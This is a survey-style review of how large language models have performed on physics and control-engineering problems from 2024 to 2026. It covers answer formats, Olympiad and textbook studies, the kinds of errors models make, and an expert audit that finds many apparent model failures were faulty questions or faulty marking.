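### Multiple choice and free response

The most direct comparison of formats comes from control engineering, the design of systems that regulate themselves, such as cruise control. Kevian, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering*, gave three models 147 undergraduate problems and had experts mark the answers. They then turned 100 of the problems into multiple-choice questions. In both formats, they asked a model to check its work whenever its first answer was wrong.

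| Model | Free response | After checking | Multiple choice | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.6% | 47.6% | 64% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 68.7% | 59% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 34.0% | 38.8% | 56% | 75% |

On free response, Claude 3 Opus was 24 points ahead of Gemini. On multiple choice, the gap shrank to 3 points and GPT-4 scored highest. Part of the change came from the researchers leaving out proofs and other problems that were hard to convert to multiple choice, but the options also contained hints about the answers.

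In one problem, the solver must find a system's output over time after someone switches on a constant input. The correct answer is 1 + e^(−2t). Claude almost always gave 2 − 2e^(−2t) when it had to write the answer itself, even after the researchers told it this was wrong. It chose correctly when the options were 1 + e^(−t), 2 + e^(−2t), 1 + e^(2t) and 1 + e^(−2t).

Gemini also chose correctly, reasoning that the system was stable and that the output had to settle at the right final value. That rules out the second and third options but not the first, which also settles at 1. Gemini's reasoning therefore doesn't justify its choice, but it got full credit because the multiple-choice marking depended only on the option chosen.

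The scores after checking are too high in both formats because only wrong answers got a second chance. A real user would not know which answers to send back, and might talk the model out of a right one. The effect is especially large with multiple choice. If every question had four options, guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 corrected 14 of its 36 wrong choices (39%) and Gemini 19 of 44 (43%), which is not much better than guessing. Claude corrected 24 of 41 (59%), which is more convincing.

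Multiple-choice options do not always help a weak model. Yeadon and Hardy noticed that GPT-3.5 often calculated an answer that was not on the list, then either refused to choose or picked the nearest option. Picking the nearest option can work if the error is small, but question writers often base the wrong options on common mistakes, so the nearest one may well be wrong.

The EPFL results show that the prompt matters more for multiple choice. These are GPT-4's scores on the English questions:

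| Prompt | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| One worked example | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Told that it is an expert | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| Step by step | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Step by step, with four worked examples | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Three imagined experts discuss the answer | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Answer, reassess, then confirm | 65.0% | 63.2% |
| Answer, then revise | 63.3% | 70.0% |

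Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 12.6 points on multiple choice but only 5 on written answers. A likely reason is that the model tends to pick a letter immediately when given a plain multiple-choice prompt, whereas a written answer usually includes some working anyway.

The written scores in this table include part marks from a marker that rarely gave zero, so although they are mostly higher, they don't show that the written questions were easier for GPT-4. Borges and colleagues also found that GPT-4 reached 50% on multiple choice in 89% of courses and on written answers in 77%.

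### Calculation and design

The control problems also allow a comparison between standard calculations and design. Grouping some of Kevian and colleagues' topics gives these first-attempt scores on free response:

| Type of problem | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background mathematics, stability and response over time (68) | 59% | 76% | 47% |
| Control system design (24) | 29% | 33% | 25% |
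| Bode and Nyquist plots (20) | 5% | 20% | 5% |

All three models did much worse on design problems. None of these problems included images, so errors in reading images can't explain the low scores. The models did even worse on problems with Bode and Nyquist plots, graphs that engineers use to judge how a system will behave. Most of those problems required reading values from an image, and GPT-4 and Claude often misread those values.

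Some of the design problems have a single right answer, but the cruise control problem has many. The controller sets the throttle using the gap between the actual and the desired speed. One number, K_p, decides how strongly it reacts to the current gap, and another, K_i, how strongly it reacts to the gap that has built up over time. The solver has to choose both so that the effect of a hill fades in about ten seconds, without the speed swinging up and down. For this car, the behaviour depends on the solutions of

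2085s² + (23.2 + 40K_p)s + 40K_i = 0

A solution of s = −0.5, for example, means that part of the disturbance fades as e^(−0.5t). The more negative the solution, the faster that part fades. The researchers' own design puts both solutions at −0.475, which gives K_p = 48.94 and K_i = 11.76.

GPT-4 and Gemini listed design steps but gave no values, so Kevian and colleagues marked them wrong. Claude aimed for solutions at −0.1 and −0.2 and proposed K_p = 48.1 and K_i = 10.4, but those values put the solutions at about −0.33 and −0.60. The researchers call this a minor calculation error and consider Claude's reasoning correct.

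Claude's mistake also happened to improve the controller. If the road suddenly gets steeper, the design Claude intended would leave the speed error at 93% of its peak after ten seconds. The values it gave by mistake would reduce that to about 16%, close to the 11% of the researchers' design. A marker who looked only at the two values, without following the working, would see a reasonable controller and miss that Claude had intended a much slower one.

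The researchers then required that the car not overshoot a new target speed by more than 1%. The system's "closed-loop zeros" were causing overshoot, and Claude missed this until the researchers told it to think about them. It then proposed K_p = 200 and K_i = 5, which met the new requirement. But with these values one solution of the equation is about −0.025, so the speed error is still around 80% of its peak after ten seconds on the steeper road.

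Whether that design is acceptable depends on how the marker reads the task. It fails the ten-second requirement if the error has to fade in that time, but its peak error is only about a third of that in the researchers' design, so the driver might hardly notice it. Claude also needed a hint from someone who already knew what was wrong, which is a lot of help on a problem that undergraduates meet early in the subject.

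Other studies contain little evidence about design. Some of the EPFL markers noted that the models could misinterpret a question, for instance by describing a specific implementation when a student would have recognized a design question. In the withdrawn MIT paper, GPT-3.5 solved 73% of exercises but only 10% of 37 project parts. GPT-4 also did that marking, so the exact figures are doubtful, though lenient marking would not easily explain the low project score. Benchmarks such as EngiBench later tested open-ended engineering tasks on a larger scale.

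## Reasoning models on textbook and Olympiad problems, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, researchers began testing whether reasoning models make fewer mistakes in physics, mostly on well-specified problems. Scores rose quickly, and by late 2025 some question sets were so easy that the best models scored about the same.

### The German Physics Olympiad

Tschisgale and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, and with school students who had entered the German Physics Olympiad. From the 105 problems set in the 2022 to 2024 competitions, they chose six on mechanics that need little or no visual information. GPT-4o received each problem under four prompts:

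- the problem alone
- a general instruction to explain every step and state any assumptions
- the general instruction plus the step-by-step prompt described earlier
- both instructions plus a worked example about a small mass going round a vertical loop

The researchers gave o1-preview only the general instruction. They collected 20 solutions to each problem in each of the five settings, 600 in all, and marked them using the official marking schemes. To get exam totals out of 48 points, they repeatedly drew one solution per problem at random and added up the marks, and they did the same with the students' solutions.

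They measured the differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

A value of 0.5 usually counts as a medium difference, and anything above 2 as huge.

| GPT-4o's prompt | GPT-4o's lead over the students | o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
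| Problem alone | 0.87 | 2.57 |
| General instruction | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| Step by step | 1.17 | 1.87 |
| Step by step, with worked example | 1.19 | 1.96 |

The lead of o1-preview over the students was d = 2.28, smaller than its lead of 2.57 over GPT-4o with the problem alone, even though the students had the lowest average. The students' scores varied far more than the models' did, and a wide spread makes d smaller. The large values for o1-preview therefore partly reflect how consistent the models were, and the gap in marks is less dramatic than "huge" suggests.

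GPT-4o scored almost the same with each of the three longer prompts (d between 0.00 and 0.10). It scored higher with all three than with the problem alone (d between 0.52 and 0.65), but the marking schemes give credit for explained steps, so some of that gain may come from GPT-4o showing more of its working.

The worked example did help on one problem, about rocket launches and satellites. The example used energy conservation and centripetal force, which two parts of the problem require. GPT-4o's results on that problem also changed significantly under every prompt when the researchers collected a second batch six weeks later, although they requested the same dated version of the model. If someone tests two prompts at different times, a difference in the results could easily come from the timing instead of the prompts.

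### Were the students at a disadvantage?

The comparison with students is less fair than the averages suggest. Two of the six problems came from the first round of the Olympiad, which students do at home over an extended period. On those two, GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students' with any prompt. The other four came from timed exams, where students may have run out of time or skipped a problem. The rocket problem, for example, came near the end of its exam. GPT-4o clearly beat the students on three of these four.

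The result for o1-preview is stronger because it also beat the students on both homework problems. It had a significant lead on every problem except one about a bat chasing an insect.

The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, since four of the six problems were public with solutions before their training data ended in October 2023. Results on the two unpublished problems don't show whether this affected the scores. Both models got nearly full marks on one, about the best angle for pulling a sled, but every GPT-4o solution to the other, the bat problem, contained an algebra error.

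### The helicopter, the iceberg and the rocket

The solutions lost marks for reasons that a final score would hide. One of the homework problems asks how fast the rotors of NASA's Mars helicopter must turn for it to take off, given that it took off on Earth at 500 revolutions per minute. The lift is proportional to the density of the air, ρ, and to the square of the rotor speed, f. It has to balance the helicopter's weight, which depends on gravity, g:

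f_Mars = f_Earth × √((g_Mars/g_Earth) × (ρ_Earth/ρ_Mars)) ≈ 2,400 revolutions per minute

GPT-4o often assumed that the helicopter weighs the same on both planets, which would give about 3,900. In most of its solutions, it calculated the gravity on Mars correctly but then didn't use it. o1-preview didn't make this mistake and scored 9 out of 10 in all 20 attempts. It lost one mark each time because it assumed, rather than derived, how much gas the rotor pushes down each second.

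The other homework problem, about a capsizing iceberg, defeated both models in one respect. The iceberg is a block of height H, width W and length L, with W smaller than H, and the solver has to show that tipping onto its side releases energy. About 90% of the ice is under water, so when the block lies flat its centre rises towards the surface, which takes energy. Meanwhile water sinks into the space that the ice has left, which releases slightly more:

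energy released = g × L × W × H × (H − W) × (0.405 ρ_water − 0.4 ρ_ice)

With densities of 1,000 kg/m³ for water and 900 kg/m³ for ice, the last bracket is 405 − 360 = 45. None of the 100 solutions from either model included the water's contribution of 405. Without it, the bracket is −360, so tipping over would take energy and a narrow iceberg would not capsize on its own.

GPT-4o also often ignored that most of the ice is under water, even though it had just calculated the proportion. A block standing on solid ground would give a bracket of 450, which has the right sign but is ten times too large.

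The next task was to find the width that releases the most energy. The missing water doesn't affect this answer, because the bracket is a constant and W × (H − W) is largest when W is half of H. o1-preview reliably got this answer, while GPT-4o generally didn't. A marker who checked only the final answer would have missed o1-preview's mistake about the energy.

Neither model could solve the first part of the rocket problem, which asks for the drag on a cone-shaped tip. Air molecules bounce off the cone, and the solver has to work out how far each one changes direction. If the angle at the tip is 90 degrees, the surface slopes at 45 degrees, so a molecule that hits it head-on flies off sideways. The force is

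F = (π/4) × d² × v² × ρ × (1 − cos α)

where d is the width of the cone, v the rocket's speed, ρ the density of the air and α the angle at the tip. For the numbers in the problem this comes to about 43,000 newtons. Treating the tip as a flat plate would double it, because the molecules would bounce straight back. The problem gives every number and describes the cone in words, so missing data can't explain the failure. Tschisgale and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble representing the shape in space.

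On the bat problem, by contrast, some of o1-preview's lowest-scoring solutions had the correct speed, 1.7 metres per second, but used a shortcut formula without explaining where it came from. When the researchers asked, o1-preview gave a derivation that would have earned full credit. The low marks reflect how much working it wrote down more than whether it could solve the problem.

### A whole textbook

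Most physics homework is much easier than an Olympiad problem. Bralin and Rebello's 2025 study tested o3-mini on 408 text-only problems from the first volume of *Fundamentals of Physics*, the widely used textbook by Halliday and Resnick. They checked the answers by hand and found that o3-mini solved 384 (94%) of the problems in all five attempts. It did worst on the second chapter about waves, where it solved 22 of 29.

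In 2026, Bralin and Rebello repeated the test with o4-mini, a newer small reasoning model that accepts images, on 1,203 problems from both volumes. They again asked the model for five solutions to each problem.

| Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| Text only | 96% |
| With images | 79% |
| Easy | 94% |
| Medium | 88% |
| Hard | 84% |

The 96% is an average over all attempts, so it isn't comparable with o3-mini's 94%, which is the share of problems it solved in all five attempts.

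Accuracy varied little between areas of physics, from 87% in optics to 93% in thermodynamics. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard problems is statistically reliable, but only 89 problems count as hard, and the analysis doesn't control for images. If harder problems have more images, some of the drop may be due to the images.

GPT-5 marked the 6,015 solutions using the textbook's answers. Bralin and Rebello checked 600 of its marks and found 14 mistakes, or 2.3%. That error rate hardly affects a score of 79%, but o4-mini apparently failed only 4% of the time on text-only problems, and marking mistakes could account for a good part of those failures.

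### The same questions for successive models

Physicists at University College London tracked the improvement more directly by giving the same questions to successive generations of models. Mok, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compiled the questions for *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*, which tested how well chatbots could mark solutions. The set had 30 undergraduate questions from the university's exams and coursework, ten each on classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) reused them in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* to test how well chatbots could solve them.

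Donaldson and colleagues typed each question into the chatbots' websites three times and marked the answers by hand, giving credit for correct steps. GPT-4o scored about 85% in mechanics and quantum mechanics in late 2024 but only 56% in electromagnetism. A year later the researchers tested newer models on 18 of the 30 questions. The table compares every model's score on those 18.

| Model | Tested | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
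|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | late 2024 | 83.0% | 87.0% | 58.5% |
| o1 | late 2024 | 91.2% | 96.0% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini-high | early 2025 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | early 2025 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | late 2025 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | late 2025 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

GPT-5.1 lost five marks out of 483 over its three attempts. The scores in the last few rows are so close to full marks that the differences between them mean very little.

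Some of the marks that models still lose in electromagnetism have little to do with physics. One question required them to state that light is an electromagnetic wave, which they tended to take for granted. Another was about a square wire loop moving away from a long straight wire that carries a current. In the earlier tests, nearly every model scored exactly 10 out of 11 on it, because the models did the calculation correctly but gave the wrong direction for the current in the loop. Even in late 2025, the models got the direction right only some of the time.

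The 18 questions also leave out the hardest one for the early models, a circuit problem that requires the solver to see how the resistors connect. Models from 2024 got between 12% and 15% of its marks, which alone lowered their electromagnetism scores on the full set by about 11 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's score rises from 89.0% to 96.6% when the questions drop from 30 to 18. The comparison within the table is still fair, but GPT-4o's 56% on the full set is not directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 98%.

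### Do diagrams still cause trouble?

Donaldson and colleagues also wrote 15 new questions that require reading a diagram, including a version of the circuit problem. They gave these to four models in late 2025.

| Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
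| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro solved the circuit problem every time. This does not establish that models have learned to read circuits since the first test, because the researchers describe that test as text-only in one place and as a test of reading the diagram in another. If the models in the first test never saw the diagram, they had little chance of solving the problem.

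These results look very different from o4-mini's 79% on textbook problems with images. The most obvious reason is that o4-mini, a small model, came out in April 2025, seven or eight months before GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were then their companies' leading models.

The questions and marking probably account for some of the difference too. GPT-4o, first released in 2024, scored above 80% on the London diagrams. It is unlikely to have been better at physics than o4-mini, though OpenAI had updated it since its release. The London researchers gave marks for correct steps, while Bralin and Rebello counted only the final answer. Fifteen questions are also a small sample compared with the roughly 400 textbook problems with images. Nobody gave the same model both sets, so we can't say how much each reason contributes.

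In the textbook study, the kind of picture seems to matter a lot. On problems about motion along a straight line, o4-mini got 100% on those with only text but 46% on those with images, presumably because many of the images are graphs. On gravitation, it got 99% on text-only problems and 100% on those with images. Each chapter has only a handful of problems with images, so the individual scores are rough, but the perfect text-only score clearly shows that o4-mini can do the physics of straight-line motion.

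Misreading a diagram can lead to a modelling error. In one of the London questions, the diagram shows a horizontal force pushing a 25 kg box on a 40-degree slope, and the question asks for the largest force that leaves the box still. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as in many textbook problems. A horizontal push also presses the box into the slope, which increases the friction, so the right answer is about 306 newtons. Treating the force as parallel gives 195 newtons, and a student who saw only the written solution would find nothing wrong with the algebra.

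*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of images by giving models the same questions in different formats. It tested 12 models that accept images on 12 questions from the international Olympiads in physics, chemistry and biology. The models averaged 72.8% with the original image, 71.7% with an accurate written description and 49.9% with neither. The gap between the first two scores is small enough to be chance. Only four of the questions were in physics, so this is weak evidence about physics alone, but it suggests that recent models get about as much from a picture as from a good description of it.

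### Harder Olympiad problems

Zhao and colleagues also tested fourteen models from late 2025 and 2026 on whole theory exams, and another model marked the answers against the official scheme. On the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30, compared with 29.2 for the best human. Shortly before, *P1-VL* (2026) had listed the earlier Gemini 3 Pro at 25.2 on the same exam. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks for a system built on Gemini.

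Six of the fourteen models scored 29.75 on the 2026 competition paper. The companies had released all of them by May, before the competition in July, so the models are unlikely to have trained on the questions. In 2024, GPT-4V solved 10.7% of the physics problems in OlympiadBench. The two tests differ in their questions and marking, but no plausible difference in marking would explain a change of that size.

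The models answered each paper one part at a time, with their earlier answers still available. In a separate comparison on the 2025 paper, GPT-5.5 scored 25.6 when it answered part by part and 20.8 when it answered each problem all at once. The researchers gave no corrections between parts, so the gain probably came from focusing on one part at a time.

In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict all this. They collected 11,586 problems from the training materials of successful Chinese competitors. Grok 4.2, the best of 18 models, solved only 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28.1%. The competitors averaged 48.5%.

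I wouldn't take those percentages as a measure of how good the models are. o3-mini, which can't accept images, scored 26.2% without the diagrams, while GPT-5.2 scored 24.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 21.8% with them. Several leading models also did better on problems rated hard than on those rated medium. The problems may be unfamiliar, as Xu and colleagues argue, but wrong reference answers or strict marking could also produce such low scores. Physicists have found such faults in other benchmarks.

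### What happened to the three types of error?

Calculation errors became much rarer. In 2023, they caused GPT-4 to fail 4 of 16 well-specified problems (25%). o3-mini failed to solve 6% of its textbook problems in all five attempts, for any reason, so calculation errors can't account for more than that. The textbook problems are probably easier than the 2023 ones, which accounts for some of the drop.

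The remaining slips can be large. In a problem about two neutron stars falling towards each other, o3-mini took the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ and got 5.78 × 10⁵ metres per second. The correct value is 1.83 × 10⁷, about 32 times as much. The model's answer is close to the square root of 3.335 × 10¹¹, so it seems to have lost a factor of a thousand.

Algebra caused more errors than arithmetic in the German study. One problem was to find which combination of mass and radius would make objects take twice as long to fall on another planet as on Earth. Of the 100 solutions, 81 got full marks, 16 went wrong in rearranging the equation and three in simple whole-number arithmetic.

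Modelling errors remained common among the failures. Xu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6 by their main cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the physical situation | 31% |
| Misapplied physical law | 25% |
| Algebra | 18% |
| Incomplete derivation | 13% |
| Misread geometry or diagram | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 6% |

In 2023, 14 of GPT-4's 28 failures were modelling errors and 6 were calculation errors. The newer shares look similar if misapplied laws count as modelling errors and algebra mistakes as calculation errors, but they come from far harder problems. Even if modelling errors cause most of its failures, o4-mini must rarely make them on ordinary textbook problems, since it solves 96% of those.

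o3-mini made such an error on a textbook problem that supplied all the necessary data. A particle moves counterclockwise around a circle at constant speed, and the problem gives its acceleration at two moments three seconds apart. The two accelerations are at right angles, so the particle could have made a quarter or three quarters of a turn. Only three quarters of a turn fits the stated direction, which gives a radius of 2.9 metres. o3-mini's solution covered only the quarter turn, which makes the radius nine times too large.

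Zhao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Olympiad exams, where the models' physics errors usually start with a wrong approximation or definition and carry into later parts. For example, in the 2025 exam, GPT-5 wrote detailed equations for a mechanical system but missed a constraint on the total force, and got no marks for the two parts that depended on it.

These studies provide little evidence about assumption errors, because nearly all their problems supply the data. GPT-4o's claim that the helicopter weighs the same on Mars as on Earth is a bad assumption in the everyday sense, but it counts as a modelling error here because the problem gives the planet's mass and size.

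### Training or tools?

A model may make fewer calculation errors because it has learned to work more carefully, or because it uses a calculator or a program for the arithmetic. The two textbook studies are the best evidence that careful working is enough for most homework. Bralin and Rebello used OpenAI's API and describe no calculation tool in either study. They suggest adding one to fix the slips that o3-mini still made.

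Training for reasoning plausibly helps with arithmetic, and may help with modelling, because the model writes out more intermediate steps and can review them before it answers. In the German study, o1-preview used the Martian gravity it had calculated and accounted for most of the iceberg being under water, while GPT-4o often treated each part of a problem in isolation.

A calculator would have caught the neutron star error but not the iceberg error, because evaluating the wrong energy formula more precisely still gives a wrong answer. Code could help indirectly if a model used it to simulate the situation and compare the results, but none of these researchers tested that.

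The German study cannot separate the two explanations. Tschisgale and colleagues ran GPT-4o without tools but used o1-preview through the ChatGPT website, where they saw no sign of hidden access to tools but couldn't rule it out. The London researchers used the websites for all their models, so tools may have contributed to the near-perfect scores of late 2025.

Reasoning models also differ from older ones in more than their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which Xu and colleagues class as a standard model, did about as well as o3-mini-high on the London questions, so better general training was evidently enough for undergraduate problems of that kind. On the harder PhysElite problems, o3-mini scored 26.2% and DeepSeek-V3 17.0%, both without diagrams.

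Comparisons within a single model are more informative. In the basketball problem described earlier, GPT-5 hardly ever treated the ball as hollow when set to minimal reasoning but always did when set to medium. The problem involves little arithmetic, so the extra reasoning must have changed the model's assumption about the ball. The equivalent test for calculation would give one model the same problems with and without its code tool, but none of the three research groups did this.

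## Experts re-mark the physics benchmarks, 2026

By 2026 the best models scored close to full marks on undergraduate and Olympiad physics, but published scores on harder questions were still low. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models did not solve most of the benchmark's research-level problems. Early results were no better on CritPt, a set of unpublished problems written by more than 50 physicists. The technology site The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% and concluded that top systems were still far from working as autonomous scientists.

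Those scores did not match the experience of physicists who used the models in their own work. In September 2026 Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, published an audit in which physicists checked the questions and the marking. They found that most of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad marking.

### How the audit worked

The audit covers text-only questions with definite answers from six benchmarks. The questions in UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics come from existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory, which deals mainly with solids and liquids) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a general test).

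On four benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. The reviewers assigned each case to one of the three groups described earlier. "Model error" means any mistake by the AI model, not just a modelling error.

| Benchmark | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors | Total |
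|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 1 | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| PHYBench | 3 | 40 | 13 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 0 | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 8 | 4 | 86 | 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 2 | unknown | 30 | 32 |
| CritPt | 5 | unknown | 21 | 26 |
| All | 19 | 95 | 194 | 308 |

The model was responsible for only 19 of the 308 errors (6%), but that total mixes two kinds of count. Thirty of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions were faulty, yet GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 61% before the audit, so it must have received credit on some of the faulty ones. The figure for the other four benchmarks is more consistent because it counts only rejected answers. The auditors blamed the model for 12 of those 250 rejections (4.8%).

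### A correct answer that a program rejected

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, and a fourth ball rests on top. A rope around the lower three, at the height of their centres, stops them from sliding apart. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from a lower centre to the top one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). Each lower ball pushes on the top ball along that line with a force N, and the three pushes together hold up its weight:

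3N × √(2/3) = P, so N = P/√6

The top ball pushes back just as hard. The sideways part of that push is N/√3, or P/(3√2), and it drives each lower ball outwards. The rope pulls each lower ball back in two directions 60 degrees apart, with a combined force of √3 × T. Therefore

T = P/(3√2 × √3) = P/(3√6) ≈ 0.136P

On one PHYBench question, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. But PHYBench's marking program, which scores how closely one formula resembles another, gave the model zero.

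The problem was even worse on PRISM-Physics. Its program accepted 26 of 100 answers and rejected another 48 that the auditors considered correct. It therefore missed about two-thirds of the correct answers, compared with about 14% for the mathematics programs described earlier. In one case, about how deep a diver sinks, the reviewer noted that the two answers were identical.

### Wrong answer keys and missing conventions

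Some reference answers fail a quick sanity check. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄)

The reference answer was −√2. But a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the ratio can't be either. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2. The question writer had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last line.

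Other questions leave out something that the solver needs. A CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy, to three decimal places, of the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit on a honeycomb grid and interact with their neighbours. The grid in the question has 12 spins joined by 18 links, and the strength of each link is 1. Physicists describe such spins in two common ways, either with Pauli matrices σ, whose values are +1 and −1, or with spin operators S, which are half as large. The energy of a link depends on the product of two spins:

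S₁S₂ = (σ₁/2) × (σ₂/2) = σ₁σ₂/4

The energy is therefore four times smaller with spin operators than with Pauli matrices. If every link could reach its lowest value at once, which this model doesn't allow, the total would be −18 with Pauli matrices and −4.5 with spin operators. A solver could do everything right and still be out by a factor of four. The expert fixed the question by writing out the full formula for the energy.

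### Is a missing assumption a fault or a test?

The audit treats a problem as faulty if it leaves out a necessary assumption, whereas the 2023 study of forty problems treated supplying that assumption as part of the skill being tested. The coffee cup problem would be faulty under the audit's rule because it doesn't give enough information to determine a single value for the friction between the cup and the roof.

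Both approaches make sense because the questions leave out different kinds of information. A solver can't use physics to work out which notation was intended in the Kitaev question, but the friction on a car roof is a physical property that someone who knows about materials can narrow down to a useful range.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in Humanity's Last Exam that falls somewhere between well-specified and open-ended. The question uses a formula for metal fatigue but does not say how many load cycles to assume. Ten million and one million are equally standard choices, but the answer key accepts only the first. The question would be a reasonable test of engineering judgement if the marker accepted either choice.

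The audit's corrected scores therefore apply only to well-specified problems. The closest comparison from 2023 is GPT-4's 62.5% on problems with full data, not its 8.3% on problems without it, although the newer questions are far more advanced.

One faulty PRISM-Physics question gives limited evidence of how GPT-5.6-Sol handles missing data. It asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and lists three times to choose from, but gives no distance or speed. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, but the model replied that nobody could determine the answer from the information given.

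### Scores before and after

These are GPT-5.6-Sol's results on the three expert-written benchmarks. Each is an average over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

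CMT-Benchmark is the fairest comparison. The experts repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the same marking procedure scored the answers both times.

The rise on HLE-Physics is much weaker evidence. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol got about 95 of 202 questions right on average, and afterwards it got about 91 of 116. The percentage rose because the researchers dropped 86 faulty questions, all of which the model had failed in up to five attempts. It had already given an accepted answer to 104 of the remaining 116, and the auditors did not check those 104 for faults.

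Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the dropped questions correctly and lost the mark only because the reference answer was wrong. This happened with the star question. Their point is reasonable, but they did not repair and re-mark the 86 questions, so nobody knows how many the model would have got right.

Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found wrong or unphysical reference answers to 16. Their work is a useful check because they did not select questions by whether a model had failed them. Of the 90 questions in their main set, they dropped 11 as unsuitable and corrected the answers to another 14, for a total of 25 (28%). The Yale auditors found faults in at least 43% of their 202 questions. They may have been stricter, but the two sets also differ because Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice and recall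 questions. Marked against the corrected answers, three slightly older models were right 65% of the time.

CritPt shows the largest rise, but only a little of it came from repairing questions. Before the experts changed any wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they reviewed. The official answers are not public, so the experts worked out their own. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in marking.

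Access to tools probably also contributed. The earlier score of 32.3% comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the problems without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools, according to its page *CritPt Benchmark*. The Yale team gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools through OpenAI's Codex. Tools can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in the audit and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%.

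The experts lacked the time and expertise to review the other 14 CritPt problems, and dropped two others that they could not repair. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 16, it would have solved 67.5% of the full set, more than twice the earlier score. Ansari and colleagues also cite a version that Anthropic repaired separately, on which its own model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 88.4%.

CritPt has since been revised by its creators, and Artificial Analysis now uses the new version's harder problems in its overall ranking of models. The firm still lists results for the original version, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 35.7%. A CritPt score is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

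### How reliable were the auditors?

The PhD students saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before choosing a label, which could easily have made them more sympathetic to the model. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. But only one person reviewed each of those questions, and reviewers could use AI tools.

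Two students labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer decided. In 34 of those cases the choice was between a faulty question and faulty marking, neither of which is a model error. If the other 22 were all model errors, the model's share of the rejections would rise from 4.8% to at most 14%. The disagreements make the exact counts uncertain but don't change the main result.

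### Mistakes that remained after the corrections

GPT-5.6-Sol still got fewer than two of four attempts right on 45 of the 462 questions left across the six benchmarks. In some cases it answered a related question instead of the one asked. One HLE-Physics item asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that correct for double counting in particle physics. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then added their reciprocals and got about 0.09. It may have done this because physicists normally divide by these factors.

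Other answers overlooked a case that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question covers the case where electrons cannot hop between sites. Such a material cannot superconduct, but in all four attempts the model accepted the claim that it does.

The model also applied correct results where they do not hold, most clearly in a question about an exploding projectile. After a shell breaks up in mid-air, the average position of the pieces follows the shell's original path, but only until the first piece lands.

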